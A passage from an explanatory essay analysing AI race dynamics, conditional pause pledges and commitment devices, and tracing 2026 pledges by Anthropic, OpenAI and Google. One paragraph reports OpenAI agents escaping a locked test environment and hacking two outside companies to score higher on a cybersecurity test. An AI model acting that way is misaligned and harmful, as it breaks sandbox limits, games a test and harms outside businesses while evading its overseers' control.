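The paper's results are all for two firms. A third firm's effect on the cutoffs would depend on how it changed the other two firms' profits. Each firm would also have one more rival to monitor. If any departure from restraint set off a permanent race, cheating by one firm, or a false report of it, would end restraint for all three.

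### A moratorium between rival states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar three-part answer using a model in which two states cannot respond to each other's choices. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race toward superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states suffer a loss of *C*. A state that pauses removes that danger from its own system but is less likely to win.

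Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability have a large effect on who wins. Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The paper's formulas then imply that a state should join its rival in pausing if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (*C* ≥ 1.6). If *C* is at least 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, the states are in an assurance game, in which each should pause only if the other does.

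The thresholds change if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The state behind has little to lose by racing and will join a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. Above that level, a joint pause is the only equilibrium, because the leader would pause anyway. Between near-equal rivals, a joint pause is possible at a lower level of fear, but mutual racing also remains an equilibrium up to a much higher level, so they depend more on trusting each other.

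Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, but leave the calculation to future work. They also cite surveys and government statements as signs that perceived *C* is rising. *The Selfish Moratorium*, in which KU Leuven's research group Chair Ethics and AI summarizes the same work, adds that current investment suggests the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the costs. It also warns that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that both sides want.

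In the assurance game between 1.6 and 8.9, each state chooses without seeing what the other does. If one state could stop first, permanently and visibly, the other's best response would be to stop too, so mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. The same change produces the more hopeful result that *Racing to Ruin* finds with perfect monitoring.

### Why firms race even when they expect to lose by it

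Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less hopeful about firms that choose only once. In their model, firms in a crowded industry race even when racing has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the university two of the economists are affiliated with, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

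Suppose, for example, that AGI has an even chance of being worth 12 to the firm that builds it and an even chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 20. A firm that could decide for everyone would not build it, because it would expect to lose 4. But if two rivals are going to build it regardless, the firm expects to lose 10 by staying out and 8 by joining as an equal competitor, so it joins even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

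Leaving the race would help this firm only if its rivals responded, and the economists find that they can. When one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Gan is less optimistic about partial restraint, finding that with three companies, rivals might answer a small cut by speeding up. *Racing to Ruin* avoids part of this problem because it assumes a firm either develops at full speed or stops for good, but its results therefore have little bearing on a company that merely slows down.

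UChicago Harris also reports a different explanation for executives who call for regulation while investing billions in AI. A company may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, itself included, and still race until there is one.

### Why news of a stop helps and news of a close race may not

Once the danger is high enough, a developer wants to stop if its rival has stopped, so news of one stop encourages another. But learning that a rival is close behind gives a developer a reason to take fewer precautions, since doing so could decide who wins.

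In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of their 2024 article, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) examine when the second kind of news is harmful. They vary how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any advantage guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, a developer gains less by cutting corners on safety, and publishing everyone's capabilities often makes the race safer than letting each developer know only its own.

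That benefit comes from developers that are far apart. In a less decisive race, they take much more care once they know their relative positions. Near-equals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have a strong reason to compete.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's system can cause a disaster too, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each developer relies on the other's safety work and does less of its own. Near-equal developers may all end up with systems powerful enough to be dangerous, so this result could apply to them even after one has won.

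In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms are level throughout and both know it, but this knowledge does no such harm. The firms can't trade safety for speed, and each can respond when the other stops. In the models where information does harm, developers choose their precautions once and can't respond later. The danger therefore comes from telling developers that they are close without also giving them a way to see each other stop.

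In practice, it is hard to show whether developers are complying without also revealing who is ahead. A rival can confirm that a company has stopped only by checking what it is building, and pacing requires regular measurements of capability. But the threat that supports pacing depends only on whether each developer has kept to the agreed pace, so rivals would need only a yes or no answer, which would not reveal who was ahead.

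## What would make a mutual pledge believable?

A commitment is credible only if the other side believes that its maker will keep it. A developer can't tell from a report that rivals are complying today what they will do years from now, when the pledge they all signed takes effect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and much of their analysis also applies to companies.

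### Why a pledge gets harder to keep

While the trigger is remote, a developer gives up little by promising to stop, because the trigger may never come and the developer may be the leader if it does. Once the developer knows it is behind, keeping the promise means giving up a real chance of winning. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

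In the earlier race game, the first developer to reach AGI gets 10, any other gets 2, and racing lowers everyone's payoff by 1 through the risk of disaster. Three equal developers considering a pledge each expect 4.67 if everyone keeps it and 3.67 from a race, so all three sign. Six months before AGI, a follower that stands down gets 2. If the lead changes hands as often as in the earlier example, a follower that breaks its promise while the other stands down has a 37 percent chance of winning and expects about 3.95. The penalty for breaking the promise would therefore have to be almost 2 to deter it.

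If all the stakes turned out to be ten times as large, the penalty would have to be almost 20. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look substantial today may look trivial to whoever is about to acquire powerful AI. They also describe a type shift problem, where the people in charge may change or come to want different things as dominance gets closer. A chief executive's sincere promise in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what the company will do in 2029.

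A developer may be able to avoid standing down without breaking its pledge, by deciding that the trigger hasn't been met. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, under which certain capabilities would have required a slowdown. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but the company has since dropped the binding version.

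### What could bind a developer

A developer can make its promise more credible by giving someone else the power to prevent or punish a breach. How much this helps depends on who holds that power and who can take it away.

| Device | Who could enforce it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Staff, customers and the press, through criticism | The developer, by changing the test |
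| Contract with penalties | The other parties, through a court or arbitrator | All the parties together, or one that would rather pay |
| Charter provision | Directors, or anyone entitled to sue them | Whoever can amend the charter |
| Trustees who can halt work | The trustees | Whoever can dismiss them or stop paying them |
| Assets held by a third party | The holder, by confiscating them | The holder, by returning them early |
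| Reputation with staff | Employees, by leaving | The developer, by persuading or replacing them |

Published tests are the weakest device because the developer usually writes them, runs them and interprets the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the twelve companies it reviewed had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if their safety measures proved insufficient. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that each laboratory publish in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. They would put the binding consequences in a contract, because a limit that binds only the first company to adopt it puts that company at a disadvantage.

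If developers make their pledge a contract, they can sue a rival that breaks it, though competition law may limit what they can sign. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a review of commitment devices that contracts can't cover every case and are costly to enforce. A stand-down contract would have to define "stop" and "close to AGI" years in advance, and a lawsuit over either term could continue after the race had ended.

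Private agreements between rivals have worked before. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how New York's banks policed one another in the years before the Federal Reserve existed. If rumours spread about a member, the banks' shared clearing house would inspect it, and a bank that failed the inspection faced suspension or expulsion. Expulsion was a serious punishment because a bank needed the clearing house to do business, but an AI developer expelled from a stand-down pledge would be free to race.

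OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is part of a statement of principles on its website, which the company can rewrite. A provision in a company's legal founding documents would be harder to remove, but its directors would still decide whether the trigger had been met. Trustees could make that decision instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying outside supervisors from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute, and giving the power to halt work to someone the laboratory can't dismiss. Even then, the supervisor has to be willing to use that power. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

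Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much. Patell and Guest point out that an actor who plans to cheat will pay as readily as an honest one, because it has even more to gain if others believe it. A deposit that a developer loses only if it breaks its promise is better. In the example above, a deposit of 2 from each developer would be enough. In practice, the deposit would have to be comparable to what a company hopes to gain by winning, and whoever held it would have to judge whether a breach had occurred. If rivals received the forfeited money, they would have a reason to allege a breach.

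Staff can enforce a pledge quickly if the company can't do without them. But they have to know that their employer is breaking it, and those who own shares may lose money if the company stands down. *Conditional Recall* also notes that reputation works only when players are patient. A company that expects to win everything within six months may care little whether people trust it afterwards.

### "I will stop if you stop"

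Developers want above all to avoid acting alone. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore suggests that laboratories make conditional commitments when a safety measure would be costly and ineffective if only one of them adopted it. Suppose A promises to stop if B stops, and B promises to stop if A stops. Both keep their promises if they both stop, but also if neither does.

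Some combinations of conditional pledges can't be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, two AI developers that each promised to stay a month behind the other could not both comply.

One solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. For example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can do better by switching. Hiring a flexible lawyer is also safe, because that lawyer will be aggressive toward a tough opponent.

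*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) reached a similar result with computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once. One such program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the earlier payoffs for *c* = 1, if both developers submit this program, they hold back and get 6 each. If one submits a different program, the other's program races, and the developer that switched gets at most 5.

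This removes the ambiguity, since two such programs can only produce joint restraint, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will submit those programs. If B's program always races, A can do no better than race, so mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs take whatever actions most limit that player's payoff. In a race of three developers, two would hold back only if the third submitted the same program as theirs, and would otherwise race.

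### Which agreements can such commitments support?

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. With *c* = 1, each of two developers can secure 5 by racing. Joint restraint gives each 6, so commitments can support it. A stop-and-assist agreement gives the leader 10 and the follower 2, so the follower would refuse unless the leader paid it at least 3.

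Near-equal developers could draw lots instead. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract for a different dispute in which each party submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. One party gets the prize if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does. Two AI developers could decide this way which of them continues, and each would have an expected value of 6. Three developers could each submit 0, 1 or 2, and the remainder when the total is divided by three would determine which one continues.

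A lottery would avoid the unreliable test scores and the race to be ahead on a particular date. But the losers would still have to stand down after learning they had lost, so their commitment would have to be one they couldn't withdraw.

### Readable and irrevocable commitments

These results assume that each side can read the other's commitment, know that it is the one in force, and rely on it not to change. AI companies meet these conditions poorly. Their decisions depend on private plans and on executives who can change their minds, and even real computer code can be altered after a rival inspects it.

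Tennenholtz's programs also have to match exactly, so two developers whose pledges meant the same thing but used different words would end up racing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but with a small probability cooperates without simulating. That small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

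With three developers, each simulation would start two more. If every program decided independently whether to cooperate outright, each would have to do so at least half the time to guarantee that the simulations ended. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* offers programs that avoid this problem with more than two players.

Companies can make their commitments match more simply by signing the same document. Kalai and colleagues describe a property office with many possible contracts, none of which takes effect unless both buyer and seller sign it. The parties have to talk first to agree on one. A joint pledge that took effect on the last signature would work the same way for AI developers, but they would still need someone to enforce it.

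Computer chips might eventually help make a pledge believable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that a user could lock to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to remove the rules early. The chips could prove to rivals that they were locked, and the rivals would lock theirs in return. If everyone promised to renew well before the lock expired, a failure to renew would warn the others. This is close to an irrevocable, readable commitment, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. The lock also wouldn't restrict chips that lack it, so rivals would still have to detect secret work.

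### When one of three developers stays out

Suppose developers A, B and C would each gain 4 from stopping together, compared with a three-way race. If only A and B stop, C gains 6 because it has lost its closest rivals. A and B each gain 1 if C then takes far more care, but each lose 4 if a fourth developer is close behind and C keeps racing.

| Type of pledge | If C refuses to join | A and B each get | C gets by refusing | C gets by joining |
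|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges between each pair | A and B stop | 1 or −4 | 6 | 4 |
| One pledge conditional on all three | Nobody stops | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One pledge that binds once two have joined | A and B stop | 1 or −4 | 6 | 4 |

Pairwise pledges give C a reason to stay out, because A and B have promised to stop for each other whatever C does. A and B can foresee this, so they won't sign if they would lose 4. They might sign if they would gain 1, but each would rather be the one that stays out.

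The last pledge in the table has a minimum-participation clause: it binds nobody until enough developers have joined, so the first to sign does not risk stopping alone. If the minimum is two, C can still stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. If it is three, the pledge takes effect only when everyone joins, and C has to choose between 4 and 0.

C will join only if it believes that A and B would race without it. If A and B would each gain 1 by stopping as a pair, they have a reason to drop the condition after C refuses, and C may refuse because it expects them to. If they would each lose 4, they have no such reason. A pledge conditional on everyone joining is therefore most believable when a partial stop is useless, which is often the case among near-equal developers. But a single developer can block such a pledge, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or because its government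 won't let it join.

Almost all international environmental treaties set a minimum level of participation, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries accept such a minimum when they would rather benefit from others' efforts. In their model, countries choose the minimum themselves, and only some of them sign the resulting treaty. In an earlier version (2003), they add that all countries may agree on the minimum even when some don't intend to sign. A developer's support for a minimum is therefore poor evidence that it will join.

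### Breadth against depth

Environmental treaties are a useful comparison because no authority above governments can enforce them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties relying on their members' own interests can do little when many countries share a resource.

The number of parties to a pledge matters even when it is small. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes a "huge qualitative difference" between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three. Two patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish each other. With three or more, full cooperation may be impossible if the players can renegotiate, because punishing a cheat usually hurts the punishers too, and they may prefer a new deal. Larger punishments are less believable for the same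 reason.

This creates a trade-off between how many developers join and how much they promise. In the three-developer example, C gains 2 by staying out of a full stop, so the others can't keep C in if they can credibly threaten a penalty of only 1. If the pledge instead required everyone to slow down by half, and all the payoffs were half as large, C would gain only 1 by leaving, and the penalty would be just enough. All three would then get 2 each, whereas A and B would get at most 1 each if only they stopped completely.

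Barrett calls these alternatives "broad but shallow" and "narrow but deep", and argues that the broad one can be better when wide participation makes the whole effort cheaper. For AI, a broad pledge also leaves no outsider to overtake the rest. But a pledge that slows everyone only a little could still let capabilities advance faster than safety research, so half the restraint might bring much less than half the benefit.

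Conditional offers have a discouraging record in climate policy. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries adopted it. They refused, and Europe dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto Protocol, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if others did the same, and eventually settled for 8 percent. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could avoid it by insisting on a generous new target.

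Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatened to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because a ban would also have kept production from moving to those countries, and members never had to carry it out. Withholding safety research from an AI developer that stayed out of a pledge would be a poor equivalent, because it would make that developer more dangerous to everyone. Members would benefit from denying it chips, since that would slow it down, but they would need help from chip makers or governments.

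### A pledge by researchers

Employees could also make a mutual pledge without their companies. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier laboratory signed the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal gave no values for *N* or *K* and suggested first surveying researchers on what they would accept. The idea came from a moratorium by biologists on "mirror life", research they had pioneered and come to consider too dangerous.

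The proposal covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring *N* people at each laboratory is a strict minimum-participation clause, because too few signatures at one would release everyone else. If each laboratory independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 21 percent of the time. Dropping the two Chinese laboratories would raise this to 33 percent but leave them outside the pledge. The proposal raised the question of whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile.

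A website would check signers' employment and keep their names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratory. Researchers could see the threshold approaching and prepare, but they could also withdraw, because the proposal would let them revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed. This brings back the time problem, because signing commits people to little until the last few signatures are about to trigger the walkout. Ending withdrawals shortly before that point would help, though nobody could force a signer to stop work afterwards.

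Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs. In the United States, those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny. The organisers would also have to verify employees without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address.

One commenter objected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it only a little. The author replied that laboratories were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a strike by researchers becomes a weaker threat. The commenter also estimated that the laboratories they trusted least were two to five months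 behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need researchers at xAI to take part. The proposal already included xAI and Meta for that reason.

Two months later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many researchers evidently want a slowdown that covers everyone. But signing doesn't require anyone to stop work, so far fewer could be willing to walk out.

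## How have the pledges made so far held up?

AI companies have been making pledges like these since 2018, and two dropped or rewrote theirs in 2026. The table lists the main pledges in chronological order.

| Pledge | Trigger | Has it happened? | Who decides | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | Disputed | OpenAI | Left the clause out of its 2026 principles |
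| Anthropic, 2023: pause | A model outgrows its safeguards | Not by February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the pledge |
| Hassabis, January 2026: advocate a pause | Every competitor would pause too | No | Nobody named | Backed slower development in September |
| Anthropic, February 2026: delay | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or every close rival is careful | Probably not | Anthropic | Revised the policy three more times by May |
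| Anthropic, June 2026: slow or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | No | Nobody named | Gave outside evaluators access |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

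Anthropic's pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Among several near-equal developers, one careless rival would have been enough to release Anthropic from its pledge.

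Anthropic did act on one of its triggers in May 2025, when it turned on stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. It added the safeguards anyway, at what it called a reasonable cost.

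Pausing would have been a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, before it had ever been required to do so. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest standards alone. For example, it said the highest level of security in a RAND report was "currently not possible".

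At Davos a month earlier, Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a joint pause, but neither promised that his own company would stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that both men had recently suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

Semafor also quoted an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A promise gives a company little of that protection if the company can drop it as the temptation to break it grows.

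Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to play down the danger its models added. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

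### What replaced the pause

The February policy contains two new promises to delay. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. In that case, it must match their safety before proceeding.

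Among near-equal developers, Anthropic never has a significant lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. A single careless rival cancels the second. Anthropic therefore hasn't promised to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Such a race is dangerous, though a delay by Anthropic alone might achieve very little.

In a race between only two developers, the first promise would have worked well with OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. If OpenAI had stood down, Anthropic would have gained a clear lead, and its policy would have required it to use that lead for safety. But with Google close behind, Anthropic would still have lacked a significant lead after OpenAI withdrew, and would have been free to continue at full speed.

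Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in and would have to use its judgment. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose the directors, so it can change the promise without the trust's consent. According to Anthropic's version list, versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 had all taken effect by May 26, making four versions in about three months.

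### Did OpenAI reach its own trigger?

An argument circulated in March 2026 that OpenAI had already met the condition in its Charter and should stand down. This was true only if AGI was more likely than not within two years and a suitably careful rival was closer to it than OpenAI.

Both points are open to objection, because the Charter doesn't say whose forecast counts and it was unclear which rival OpenAI should have helped. Google had retaken first place on Artificial Analysis' index only the month before. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution, but it had just dropped its promise to pause.

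These objections show that the case was unproven, but also that the clause requires little of OpenAI. Its trigger is so vague that OpenAI could raise the same objections in any close race until a rival built AGI.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work. They don't include the stop-and-assist clause. Altman didn't say whether they replaced the Charter, though he promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to how it builds AI, but the Charter was still on its website in August. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the clause or given any sign that it still follows it.

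A press comparison reposted by index.vn called this a complete reversal and a sign that OpenAI would now put competitiveness first. Its evidence for the second claim is weak. In the passage it quotes, Altman says that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", which in the document means giving people less freedom to use AI in order to reduce its risks. The comparison is more convincing in pointing out that OpenAI used to make its own commitments and now often makes recommendations to others.

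The closest thing to the old clause is Altman's prediction that there will be periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. This is more like a joint pause than a withdrawal, so it suits a close race better. But Altman didn't say which problems would be serious enough, or who would decide that they had been solved.

### A pause if the others pause

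On June 4 Anthropic made the clearest conditional pause pledge so far, in *When AI builds itself*. Favaro and Clark warned there that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and said Anthropic's research institute would help build ways to check that developers had really stopped. If such checks existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

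The pledge therefore has two conditions, neither of which Anthropic can meet alone. "We expect that we would" is also a forecast of the company's behaviour, so Anthropic could act differently without breaking a promise. Favaro and Clark said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specified none of these for Anthropic. They acknowledged that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

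They also explained why Anthropic wouldn't pause first. One laboratory could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change who was in front. This agrees with the models in which one developer's withdrawal from a close race does little, though in *Racing to Ruin* a visible and permanent stop can persuade a rival to stop too.

The timing of Anthropic's warning led some observers to wonder whether it was partly meant to create excitement about the company. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that investors had just valued it at $965 billion. Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped a similar pledge in February. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in the warning but also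 "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, though the model was on Artificial Analysis' index by the end of September. OpenAI paused training again in September and acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

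No stand-down pledge required OpenAI to make these pauses. It chose to stop after seeing what its own systems had done or might do, and it didn't wait for competitors to join. The pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop for a while at its own expense. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because a rival was ahead, because a company whose agents have just broken into other businesses has legal and security reasons to stop training even if it cares only about itself.

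A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. The signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The petition set no condition that would trigger a slowdown, and nobody promised to stop.

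OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said it believed the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future". Pachocki went further in September and called for shared triggers, so that developers would at least know when that point had arrived.

### Nine hours in September

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. In January Hassabis had wanted assurance that every competitor would pause. The heads of four rival projects now publicly favoured slowing down, but they had not agreed on how much or on how to check on one another.

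In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

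*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Of the promises made in this period, Anthropic's is the most clearly kept, and it was also one of the easiest to keep. It didn't depend on what rivals did, outsiders could see whether it had been kept, and it didn't require Anthropic to slow down.

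Amodei also wrote in the essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But he said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Unless Chinese companies slow down too, or something else holds them back, American companies can't gain a year or two without losing the lead he wants them to keep.

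David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know their appeal was an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The challenge is fair to a company that says it will slow down regardless of others, but less so to one that has always said it would do so only as part of a group. Amodei had also written that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

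Seventeen days after the essay, the companies signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google then released four models between the end of September and November 18. It is hard to see what Google's endorsement of pacing changed, but the releases don't prove that the endorsement was empty, because Google had done much of the work earlier and nobody had asked it to stop releasing models.

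In his November essay proposing legislation to pace development, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible, a trigger that depends entirely on the company's own beliefs. His position is also hard to reconcile with his January preference for a joint pause and Anthropic's June pledge. A pause might be infeasible today only because nobody can verify it, as Favaro and Clark had said. But if Anthropic's chief executive also thinks a pause is undesirable, it is less clear that the company would join one once verification was possible.

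### Cheap talk or a first step?

Critics have suggested several commercial motives for Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when he made it, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A leading company does have something to gain from a slowdown that preserves its position.

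That motive can't explain why its rivals agreed. They may have had their own motives, since a follower benefits if a slowdown gives it time to catch up. Nine days before Hassabis endorsed the essay, Google's best model ranked tenth, and Musk's company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic. But having a selfish reason to support a slowdown doesn't show that a company is insincere, since leaders and followers can each find one. Shared self-interest would also make an agreement easier to reach.

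Conditional pledges are hard to judge because sincere and insincere companies make the same ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to race whatever happens can safely promise to stop if everyone else does, as long as it expects that they won't. In an assurance game, a company that wants to stop with the others makes the same promise and also races until they are ready. Karpf is right that Anthropic profits from the race in the meantime, but so would a sincere company that thought stopping alone was useless.

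We can learn more from whether a company tries to bring about the condition it set. A developer that planned to cheat during a joint pause would be foolish to let outsiders watch its training runs, so Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators counts in its favour. Its support for laws that would bind both itself and its rivals is weaker evidence, because smaller competitors might find it harder to afford compliance.

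Amodei also cites Anthropic's record as evidence, writing in November that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. This matches the better-documented cases, in which Anthropic added safeguards when the burden was manageable and withdrew a promise that might have kept it from staying at the frontier.

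### Very few tests

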